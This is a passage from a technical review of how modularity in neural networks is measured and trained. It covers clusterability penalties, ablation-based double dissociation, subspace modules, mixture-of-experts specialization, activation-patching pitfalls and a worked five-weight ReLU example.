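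They also trained a one-layer transformer on the remainder task used in *The Local Interaction Basis*. It solved the task completely with every component at maximum clusterability. It represented the input numbers with waves much like those in ordinary networks trained on this task, which suggests that it uses the same algorithm. But that comparison covers only the input representations, so it doesn't show whether each group handles its own frequencies.

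The researchers also fine-tuned existing language models, including Pythia-70m, on Wikipedia text, applying the penalty to the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers.

| Groups | Chance | C before fine-tuning | C after two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In GPT-2 small, Golechha and colleagues looked for the highest clusterability (C) each matrix could reach on its own before performance suffered. The input matrices could reach a higher C than the output matrices in every layer except the first. Gemma, the largest family they tested, performed worse when they trained it to be modular, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of performance.

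### One group on, one group off

To test what the groups do, Golechha and colleagues divided each network into four groups and ran two kinds of ablation. In the ON test, they set the activations of three groups to zero and kept one, to see whether it is sufficient for a task. In the OFF test, they zeroed one group and kept the other three, to see whether the zeroed group is necessary. A group that is both sufficient and necessary for some classes, and neither for the rest, is a good candidate for a specialist.

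In the February 2025 version, they concluded that the groups in the CIFAR-10 network had specialized. One group was sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, and they speculated that it detected a pointed front end. But they showed these class results only for the modular network. With four groups and ten classes, some class will depend most on some group in almost any network, so they needed to run the same test on a network trained without the penalty.

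The July 2025 version has a more cautious title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and a different conclusion. Golechha and colleagues now report that training for clusterability made the groups no more specialized than those in ordinary networks, whether on CIFAR-10 or in GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma.

The change is greatest for GPT-2. In February they wrote that the modular model needed only one or two groups for most of its predictions, while the ordinary model often needed three or four. In July they reported that no single group could handle about 80% of the samples.

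Part of the confusion comes from the paper interpreting the same count in two ways. According to an appendix to the February version, the number plotted for each sample was how many of the four groups failed when left on alone. A count of 1 therefore means that three groups each succeeded alone, which is a sign that they are copies. A sample that needs one specialist would have a count of 3. The main text described the same number as how many groups the model needed, and the July version still contains both interpretations.

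Only the finding that the modular CIFAR-10 network has smaller circuits held up. Golechha and colleagues automatically removed connections until only those needed for a given class remained. The circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61.25% more weights than those in the modular network, ranging from 33% to 90% across classes, so training for clusterability made the circuits a little over a third smaller.

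Smaller circuits give a researcher less to examine, but they are weak evidence of modularity. With four groups and a C near 1, about three-quarters of the weights in a matrix are close to zero, so pruning can delete them with almost no effect on the network. A better control would be a network trained with a penalty that removes just as many weights regardless of group.

### How to score high without separate functions

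C is computed on one matrix at a time, and the groups in one matrix don't have to match those in the next. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 receive signals only from input A, and neurons 3 and 4 only from input B. In the next matrix, neurons 1 and 3 feed output X, and neurons 2 and 4 feed output Y. Each matrix has a C of 1, but both outputs depend on both inputs. The n-cut would reflect this mixing, because it is computed on the whole network as one graph. If all the weights are equal, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 0.5, compared with 0 for a network that splits into two unconnected parts. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that modules spanning several layers require matching groups.

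Matching the groups across feed-forward layers would not isolate them in a language model, because attention heads also carry information between them. With four groups, each group of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small reads its own block of 192 of the 768 numbers in the residual stream. But an attention head can write the same information into all four blocks, and the penalty doesn't apply to attention, so each group may receive everything it needs to do the whole task. Even where only a few connections link the groups, those may carry enough information, as in Béna and Goodman's two-group network.

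Training can also raise C by rescaling neurons. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons, and the sum of squared incoming weights is the same for each. One neuron receives all its squared weight from its own group, and the others receive the chance share of 0.25. Rescaling that one neuron raises C from 0.26 to 0.71. There is no evidence that this happened in the networks of Golechha and colleagues, but their formula does not prevent it.

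The clusterability objective does not reward groups of neurons for doing different things. A network would get a perfect score if four groups each learned the entire task and the last layer averaged their answers.

Golechha and colleagues also argue mathematically that modular layers are simpler. The number of nearly independent directions that a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Ignoring constants, 64 neurons can represent about e⁶⁴ such directions, while four separate groups of 16 can represent 4 × e¹⁶. Splitting the layer this way would greatly reduce the search for interpretable features, but it would also somewhat limit what the layer can express. However, the smaller figure includes only directions that lie inside one group. If later layers read from several groups at once, a feature can still span them.

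### Lowering eigenvalues instead

Filan and colleagues (2021) had already tried to train networks to be clusterable, using a penalty that doesn't fix the groups beforehand. A graph is easy to divide when its Laplacian has small eigenvalues, so they added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training error with a coefficient of 0.1. Training can reduce this penalty because the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights. The researchers also normalized the weights so that the network couldn't lower the penalty without becoming more clusterable.

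The networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Each row below averages results over ten networks, and the second-to-last column shows how many of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | More clusterable than all copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
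| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the trained weights lowered it further, to 8.14. A random arrangement of the same weights was therefore more clusterable than the one training had found. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes almost any arrangement easier to divide. The trained arrangement may have scored worse partly because the penalty targets a division into up to four groups, while the n-cut in the table is for 12.

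After pruning, networks trained with the penalty were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Their error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, which Filan and colleagues describe as little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues' networks have not had a comparable shuffle test, and it would reveal little, because their groups are fixed in advance and shuffling would return C to about 1/k.

Filan and colleagues also found a method that takes less computation and changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average weight size the same. After ordinary training, fully connected networks were more clusterable, both absolutely and relative to their copies, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect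 on convolutional networks, where they used 0.8 instead of 0.6. The clusters partly reflect the random structure that the researchers imposed before training.

### Experts that are separate by design

Mixture-of-experts language models have separate parts from the start. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. Experts in the same layer have no direct connections to one another, so they are about as structurally separate as parts of a layer can be. However, evidence from 2026 indicates that most don't specialize cleanly by topic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert and grouped them into clusters by meaning. If each expert had one topic, its features would fall into one cluster. They fell into about 11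 on average in both gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for random features.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, instead describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The two descriptions need not conflict, because Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert by the text on which it contributes most to the model's output, while Lasy and colleagues examined what causes the router to choose it. How much experts specialize by language varies widely between models. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 73% of the experts in a Nemotron model were used about equally for Hebrew and English, while 56% of those in a Qwen model were used more for one of the two.

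Topic specialization is clearer among neurons than among experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contribute on text from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples from the same domain, and by 15 to 24% between domains. These neurons were spread over experts that each served several domains, although the router favoured experts that held an unusually large share of a domain's neurons. Removing a whole expert to delete one domain would therefore damage others too.

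## Looking for modules in subspaces instead of neurons

Almost every measure so far assigns whole neurons or whole weights to modules. Saha and colleagues (October 2026) argue that this misses much of the modularity in networks. They looked for modules among subspaces and found double dissociations in networks where neuron-by-neuron measures detect none. Their evidence is good for small recurrent networks but much weaker for vision and language models.

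### Two signals at 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, each either +1 or −1. If neuron 1 holds s₁ and neuron 2 holds s₂, any reasonable measure will find two modules. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.71 × (s₁ − s₂)

neuron 2 = 0.71 × (s₁ + s₂)

The layer has lost no information, because the next layer can recover s₁ by adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71, and s₂ by subtracting the first activation from the second and multiplying by 0.71. But each neuron now responds equally to both signals. Zeroing neuron 1 turns both recovered signals into (s₁ + s₂)/2, which is correct when the signals agree and 0 when they differ. If the network guesses on the zeros, it gets each signal right 75% of the time. Zeroing neuron 2 also gives 75% accuracy on both signals.

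The direction in which both neurons rise together carries only s₁, so ablating it cuts accuracy on s₁ to 50% and leaves accuracy on s₂ at 100%. Ablating the perpendicular direction does the reverse, so the layer has a complete double dissociation that ablating single neurons cannot reveal.

Structural measures also miss this modularity. If the neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged, with no ReLU, the rotated network computes the same function as the original. But every connection now has a size of 0.71, whereas half were 1 and half were 0 before the rotation. The Q of the partition that follows the two signals falls from 0.5 to 0. Such measures depend on the basis, the set of axes used to describe the activations. Single neurons are a natural choice of axes in a layer with ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. A transformer's residual stream has no comparable operation that makes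 its individual numbers a natural choice.

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of variables, as both rotated neurons do. He et al. list mixed selectivity among the problems that neuroscience shares with interpretability, where researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A change of axes can undo mixed selectivity that comes from a rotation, but it can't undo superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular. Three features in two neurons might point 120 degrees apart, and removing one direction would take away part of the other two features. No linear map can give each of the three its own independent coordinate, because the space has only two dimensions.

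### Reordering, rotating and skewing

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into one block for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by how constrained the matrix is.

At the unit level, the matrix can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. At the orthogonal level, it can rotate the activation space, which preserves lengths and angles. At the linear level, it can be any invertible matrix, so it can also stretch and skew the space. A penalty limits the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest.

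The levels are nested because every reordering is a rotation (if reflections count as rotations) and every rotation is a linear map. The strictest level at which the functions separate shows how the network arranges them.

Skewing helps when two signals lie along directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose neuron 1 holds s₁ + 0.6s₂ and neuron 2 holds 0.8s₂. Deleting neuron 2 leaves 0.6s₂ in neuron 1. A linear map can define a new coordinate, neuron 1 minus 0.75 times neuron 2, which equals s₁ exactly.

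Training adjusts matrices in small steps, which isn't possible with a reordering. Saha and colleagues therefore train a table of positive numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, then replace it with the nearest true reordering. For rotations, they take an unconstrained matrix, subtract its transpose and apply the matrix exponential, so the result is always a rotation. For the linear level, they combine two rotations with positive stretch factors.

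The training signal depends on the type of network. For recurrent networks, they train a simple linear readout on each block to do that block's task, and adjust the matrix and the readouts together. This objective rewards a block for containing enough information for its own task, but doesn't penalize it for also containing information about the other task.

For vision and language models, they use pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. One pair might show the same scene in two painting styles, and another two scenes in the same style. The loss for the content block is

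loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, partner)/τ) / sum over other inputs of exp(sim(x, other)/τ) ]

where sim measures how similar two inputs are within the block and τ sets how much the closest competitors count. Training lowers the loss by moving inputs with the same content together and the rest apart. The style block has a matching loss.

### The double dissociation index

To score a decomposition, Saha and colleagues zero one block at every time step, map the activations back and let the network continue. They then compute

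DDI = max( min(drop₁, drop₂) − max(side₁, side₂), 0 )

where drop₁ and drop₂ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the two ablations target, and side₁ and side₂ are the losses on the tasks that they should spare. The score uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, so a large effect in one direction can't hide a missing effect in the other.

They applied it to ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue for which one to report. These are the average accuracies at the linear level.

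| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the DDI is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Saha and colleagues describe the index as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation, but it can't here because each question has two possible answers. A network that guesses is still right half the time, so the largest possible drop is about 37 points. A DDI of 0.28 is therefore about three-quarters of the maximum.

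The residual row shows that the separation is incomplete. Removing the residual lowers performance by about 15 points on both tasks, so the tasks share part of the computation, or the residual holds redundant copies of what the other blocks contain.

On this task, reordering the neurons and rotating the space both gave a DDI close to 0 for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only the linear map gave a higher DDI, which levelled off once the subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions.

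The same networks show that a direction can predict a variable even if the network doesn't depend on that direction. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. Each direction explained about 77% of the variation in its variable. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

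### Softplus and tanh networks

Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks at once, using either softplus or tanh as the activation function. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, while tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. The main comparison covers two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

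They first compared how much each neuron's activation varies during each task. In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons varied mostly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Assigning neurons to tasks on this basis gave a DDI of 0.59 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh, where the side effects cancelled out the intended damage.

Searching for a better reordering of the tanh neurons raised the score only to 0.08, while a rotation reached 0.37 and a linear map 0.47. In the softplus network, a rotation scored 0.73 and a linear map 0.70. The best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation, so its lower score must come from an imperfect search or from noise in the test trials.

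The maximum possible score is higher for these tasks than for motion and colour. Accuracy counts any answer within 36 degrees of the correct direction, so a random direction is right one time in five and accuracy can drop by at most about 0.8. The tanh score of 0.47 is about 60% of that, so a good part of the possible damage either spills over to other tasks or never happens. The linear scores are also the best from all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

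Neuroscientists devised these tasks for a 2019 study, which found that softplus and ReLU networks usually formed specialized clusters of neurons and tanh networks usually didn't. They did not rule out other kinds of structure, and noted that mixing a clustered network's activations would hide its clusters from any measure of single neurons.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found signs of modules in subspaces instead of neurons. They trained networks on 15 tasks and compared which neurons were active in each phase of each task. Tanh networks grouped the task phases much as softplus networks did, but the groups were "not aligned to unit axes". Trained networks resembled one another more than untrained ones did, so the grouping came from learning.

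Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference to whether activations can be negative. Computations that could interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces. The activation patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the second needs a negative activation. If no activation can be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only if they activate separate neurons. Tanh networks allow negative activations, so their perpendicular patterns can share every neuron.

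This is probably not the full explanation. The 2019 study also tested a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, and most of those networks formed few clusters. However, *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* supports the role of sign. Its networks with a sigmoid function, which is never negative but levels off like tanh, behaved like ReLU networks on two simpler tasks.

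Driscoll and colleagues ablated clusters only where the clusters lined up with neurons. For example, removing a cluster in a softplus network that was active during delayed responses hurt only the tasks that involve a delayed response. For tanh networks, they had evidence of similar activity but did no ablations. Saha and colleagues ran those ablations, which are the most convincing part of their work.

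### Vision and language

For images, Saha and colleagues separated content (the objects and their layout) from style (texture, palette and artistic rendering). They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

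The abstract describes content and style as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the experiments do not ablate anything and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. They look up each image's nearest neighbours within a subspace and count how many share its content or its style. The content score is

(matches found in the content subspace − matches found in the style subspace) / matches found in the content subspace

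where a match is a neighbour with the same content. The style score swaps the roles. These are the scores for Swin-Base, an image transformer, using only the nearest neighbour.

| Map allowed | Content score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Linear map | 0.31 | 0.86 |

A content score of 0.31 means that the style subspace found an image with the same content 69% as often as the content subspace did. The style subspace still holds a lot of information about content, although the content subspace holds little about style. The separation looks better over 99 neighbours, where the content subspace returned 5.3 times as many images with the same content as the style subspace did. Other transformers and several convolutional networks gave similar results, but the ResNets did not. A linear map for ResNet-50 had a content score below 0.01.

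For language, Saha and colleagues asked whether syntax and meaning occupy separate subspaces. Neuroscientists have not found a reliable division between the two in the small patches of the human language network that brain scans can distinguish. Saha and colleagues paired sentences with paraphrases and with new sentences that had the same grammatical template. For example, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes shares its template with one about plants absorbing through roots. They then tested whether each subspace retrieved the right kind of partner for 627 other sentences.

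In GPT-2 XL, the largest language model the researchers tested, reordering scored 0 for both properties. A rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79. Paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, as they acknowledge, so the scores for meaning may partly reflect vocabulary. The result for syntax is more impressive because sentences with the same template share few words.

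Retrieval shows that a subspace contains information about a property, but not that the model uses that subspace. The motion and colour directions in the recurrent networks contained information about motion and colour but were nearly irrelevant to behaviour. Saha and colleagues list behavioural tests as a next step, such as removing the content subspace and checking whether the model still judges texture but no longer recognises objects.

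The subspaces also predicted activity in human brain scans. The style subspace predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, while the content subspace was better for areas that handle object recognition. This confirms that the subspaces hold different information, which is again a claim about representation. The undivided representation predicted activity in language areas better than either subspace did.

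### Did the map create the modules?

More flexible maps find separations more easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if researchers allow any non-linear map. In its experiments, non-linear maps achieved near-perfect matches even with randomly initialised networks. The paper suggests considering only linear maps when there is reason to think that the features are linear, and Saha and colleagues use only linear maps.

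Allowing only linear maps is still a weak test of modularity. If a linear readout can recover two different signals from a layer, some linear map will give each its own coordinate, even if the network never treats them separately. For vision and language models, passing this test may therefore show little more than that both signals are linearly readable.

Saha and colleagues evaluated on held-out data and also ran several controls. In one, they applied the method to related tasks, where it should fail.

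| Pair of tasks | Softplus, best linear DDI | Tanh, best linear DDI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| One task is the other plus a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tasks share a core computation | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The method had the same freedom in every row, so its flexibility alone does not produce a dissociation. But related tasks can fail to separate even in a modular network. Driscoll and colleagues found that tasks with similar requirements reused the same pattern of activity, such as a single ring-shaped memory for a direction. The modules in these networks perform steps such as remembering or categorising, so two tasks that use the same step have no separate parts for that step to remove.

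Driscoll and colleagues found that even large networks without noise reused these patterns, whereas the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned the same addition twice. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks used the same input and output neurons, while the two additions had separate ones. Both results therefore fit the idea that networks reuse computations when tasks share input and output neurons.

For the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map with 100 random maps that had the same amounts of stretching but random orientations. The random maps had an average DDI of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in this experiment and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps are a less demanding test than the related tasks, because a random 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space captures little of any particular computation.

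For Swin-Base, training with shuffled content and style labels reduced the scores to roughly chance. The method also did not separate an image's content from the category of the digit it shows, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. These tests rule out overfitting to arbitrary labels, but they don't show whether the model uses the two subspaces for different purposes.

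No experiment includes an untrained network. This matters little for the recurrent networks, because an untrained one can't do the tasks and has no accuracy to lose, but it matters a lot for the vision models. Colour and texture are simple properties of the pixels, and a network with random weights might pass on enough information for a linear map to separate them from layout. Without an untrained network for comparison, we can't tell how much of the separation comes from training. The language model experiments also lack the shuffled-label control.

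### How learned subspaces mislead

Interpretability researchers already had reasons to distrust learned subspaces. In activation patching, they replace part of a model's activations with the values from a different input. If the output changes to match that input, the part appears to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail when the part is a subspace.

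Suppose a layer has an unused direction, which differs between two inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a perpendicular dormant direction, which could affect the output but is always 0. Written as (unused, dormant), the activations are (2, 0) for input A and (0, 0) for input B. Copying the whole activation from A to B gives (2, 0), which doesn't change the output because later layers ignore the first number. Copying only the component along the diagonal between the two directions gives (1, 1), which changes the output because the dormant direction is now active, although it is 0 for both inputs.

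A search for a subspace that changes the output will readily find this diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a language model that had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object. A learned direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks on how the model uses it, so the method can succeed. Other researchers dispute their interpretation of the dormant pathway.

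*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examined a related warning sign, in which part of a state has a larger effect than the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 10 and one part moves it by 30, the remaining parts must move it by −20. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

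The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit, so it favours such directions. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in that last state by changing only the objective, so that its target was the effect of replacing the whole input.

Ablation has the same weakness as patching. In the example above, removing the diagonal component from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which pushes the dormant direction to a value it never takes. The damage would make the diagonal look necessary, although the network never used the information in it.

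Saha and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem than methods that train directly for an effect on the output. Their objective measures whether each block contains enough information for its task, although they use a rough estimate of the dissociation to choose among saved versions of the map. The random maps also caused almost no selective damage, so disturbing the activations is not enough on its own to produce their result.

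Zeroing a subspace still cannot show what it encodes. A stronger test would replace the motion block with its value from a trial with the opposite motion. If the block carries the motion evidence, the network should reverse its answer about motion and keep its answer about colour. Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference would apply too, since the reversal should be no stronger than when the whole state is replaced.

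## Why the measures disagree, shown on a five-weight network

The same tanh network scores 0.00 when measured neuron by neuron and 0.47 after a linear map. The source of such a difference is hard to trace in a network with thousands of weights, but a network with five weights is small enough to score by hand.

It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. There are two hidden neurons and two outputs:

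h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y1 = h1, y2 = h2

y1 repeats the first input, and y2 counts how many inputs are on. All five weights are 1. The obvious partition puts x1, h1 and y1 in group A and x2, h2 and y2 in group B. Four of the five connections lie inside a group. The fifth, from x1 to h2, connects the two groups because the count depends on both inputs.

### The structural scores

In group A, x1 and h1 have degree 2 and y1 has degree 1, for a total of 5. In group B, h2 has degree 3 and the other two have degree 1, which is also 5. Four-fifths of the connections are inside groups, and chance predicts one-half, so

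Q = 4/5 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.30

n-cut = 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40

No other partition of the six neurons has a higher Q, and no other division into two groups has a lower n-cut. A Q of 0.30 only just reaches the usual threshold for real modules, but the highest possible Q for two groups is 0.5.

The network looks worse on relative clusterability. Its first layer has four possible connections, one of them absent, and its second has four, two of them absent, so shuffling within layers can produce 24 arrangements. The best two-way split has an n-cut of 0.40 in 12 of them, 0.48 in four and 0.83 in eight. No arrangement has a lower n-cut than the original, but half match it, so its wiring gives no evidence of modularity beyond what comes from having few connections. Filan and colleagues got a similar result when they divided pruned MNIST networks in two. Without dropout, the n-cut averaged 0.333, against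 0.330 for the shuffled copies.

### What the hidden neurons do

A weight mask trained on y1 would keep two weights, x1 to h1 and h1 to y1. A mask trained on y2 would keep the other three. The masks share no weights, so IoU and IoMin are both 0, and deleting the weights in either mask leaves the other output perfect. This is the best possible result for specialization, but the division differs from the one Q found. The mask for y2 includes the connection that crosses the border, and both masks use the neuron x1, which the weight-based definition of Csordás and colleagues allows.

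Ablation gives a complete double dissociation between the hidden neurons. Setting h1 to zero makes y1 always 0, which is right half the time, and leaves y2 perfect. Setting h2 to zero leaves y1 perfect, but y2 is then right only when both inputs are 0, a quarter of the time. Accuracy drops by 50 points for y1 and 75 points for y2, so the double dissociation index is 0.5. The index can't go higher here because an output of 0 is right for y1 half the time by chance.

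Ablating the whole groups gives a different result. Group A contains x1, which h2 also needs, so removing the group cuts y2 to 50% as well as y1. This side effect is as large as the smaller intended drop, so the index falls to 0. Clustering the weights and then ablating the clusters would show no double dissociation, even though ablating only the hidden neurons would show a perfect one.

The two hidden neurons are also strongly related. The variance of h1 is 1/4, the variance of h2 is 1/2, and their covariance is 1/4, so their correlation is 0.25 / √(1/8), or about 0.71. h2 is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once h1 is known, only x2 is still uncertain, which leaves 1 bit. The mutual information between the neurons is therefore 0.5 bits.

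None of this passes from one neuron to the other. No path connects h1 to h2, so setting h1 doesn't change h2, and the interventional information from h1 to h2 is 0. The interventional information from x1 to h2 is 0.5 bits. Setting x1 to 0 makes h2 either 0 or 1, and setting it to 1 makes h2 either 1 or 2. Under either setting, h2 is 1 half the time, which is as likely as in normal running and contributes 0 bits. The other half of the time, h2 takes the other value, 0 or 2, which is now twice as likely as in normal running and contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

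The measure of Janzing and colleagues, which takes the other input, x2, into account, gives 1 bit for the same connection because x2 and h2 together determine x1. The 0.5 figure counts only the information h2 gives about x1 on its own. So even two interventional measures can differ by a factor of two on one connection with no noise.

For the loss Hessian, suppose the network trains on the squared error of each output, with targets t1 and t2:

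L = (y1 − t1)² + (y2 − t2)²

Each neuron has its own term in the loss, so the mixed second derivative is 0 and the neurons look completely separate. This result depends on the choice of loss. If y1 and y2 were instead scores for two competing classes, the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) would turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one score would then change the effect of raising the other, and the normalized Hessian similarity between h1 and h2 would be 1, its maximum, even though the weights and activations would be the same.

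Some researchers compute several relations for the same network. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, applies Newman's modularity separately to a structural and a functional matrix. It also uses one index for how strongly each group of neurons connects to one of two outputs and another for how differently each group correlates with them. In the five-weight network, the weights show complete separation, since each hidden neuron feeds one output, but the correlations do not, because h1 has a correlation of 1 with y1 and 0.71 with y2.

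### The same function with different weights

Suppose we now multiply both incoming weights of h2 by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10. The activation of h2 becomes a tenth of what it was, and the larger outgoing weight cancels this change, so both outputs stay the same on every input. The groups also stay the same.

The connections now have a total weight of 12.2, and only 0.1 of it crosses the border. Group A has a total degree of 4.1 and group B has 20.3, so

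n-cut = 0.1/4.1 + 0.1/20.3 = 0.029

Q = 12.1/12.2 − (4.1/24.4)² − (20.3/24.4)² = 0.27

The network is now almost perfectly modular by n-cut but slightly less modular than before by Q. The crossing connection is now tiny, which improves both scores, but group B holds 83% of all the connection ends. By chance, 72% of the weight would then fall inside groups, up from 50%, and this lowers Q by more than the weaker crossing connection raises it. The n-cut has no such penalty for unequal groups.

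| Measure | All weights 1 | After rescaling h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| n-cut | 0.40 | 0.029 |
| Share of squared weight inside groups, first layer | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overlap of the two masks | 0 | 0 |
| Double dissociation index, h1 and h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of h1 and h2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Correlation of h1 and h2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mutual information of h1 and h2 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
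| Interventional information, h1 to h2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional information, x1 to h2 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Loss Hessian between h1 and h2, squared error | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the clusterability score that Golechha and colleagues use as a training target. All the structural scores change, and almost all the functional ones stay the same. The exception is covariance, which depends on the size of the activations, and dividing by the neurons' variances removes that dependence. Ablation scores stay the same when the replacement value is zero or the neuron's average, but can change when it is random noise of a fixed size. Noise of 0.1 is small for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 2 but large for one that ranges from 0 to 0.2.

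This freedom exists because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive number α. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If the neuron has a bias, the bias must also be multiplied by α, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) specifies in its definition of the symmetry. Each hidden neuron has its own factor, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons belongs to a family with 1,000 adjustable factors, and every member computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls this family the network's ReLU scale orbit. Tanh lacks this scaling property because its output levels off.

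If c is the factor on h2's incoming weights, the n-cut of the two groups is

n-cut = c/(4 + c) + c²/(3c² + 2)

The n-cut of these groups can take any value between 0 and 1.33, depending on c. With c = 10, it is 1.05 and Q is −0.02. A search would then replace these groups, because grouping x1 with h2 gives an n-cut of 0.36. Rescaling one neuron has therefore changed both the score and the module x1 belongs to.

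Rescaling can hide a border between modules only if a neuron's connections across it are all incoming or all outgoing. If h2 also connected to y1, shrinking its incoming weights would enlarge the weight of that outgoing connection. But in a trained network, many neurons will have more crossing weight in their incoming connections than in their outgoing ones, or the reverse, so rescaling can still change the scores.

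Filan and colleagues guarded against this when they trained networks with a penalty on the Laplacian's eigenvalues. After every training step, they took each hidden neuron in turn and did the following:

1. They computed the length of the neuron's incoming weights and bias together, which is the square root of their sum of squares.
2. They multiplied the incoming weights and bias by √2 divided by this length, which makes the new length √2.
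3. They multiplied the outgoing weights by the inverse factor, so that the function stayed the same.

They chose √2 because it suits a standard way of setting a ReLU network's starting weights.

h2's incoming weights start at 1 and 1, so their length is already √2. The rescaling changes them to 0.1 and 0.1, with a length of 0.14. Step 2 then multiplies them by 10 and step 3 divides the outgoing weight by 10, which undoes the rescaling. In both versions, h1's incoming weight becomes 1.41 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.71. The two versions are now identical, with an n-cut of 0.39 and a Q of 0.30.

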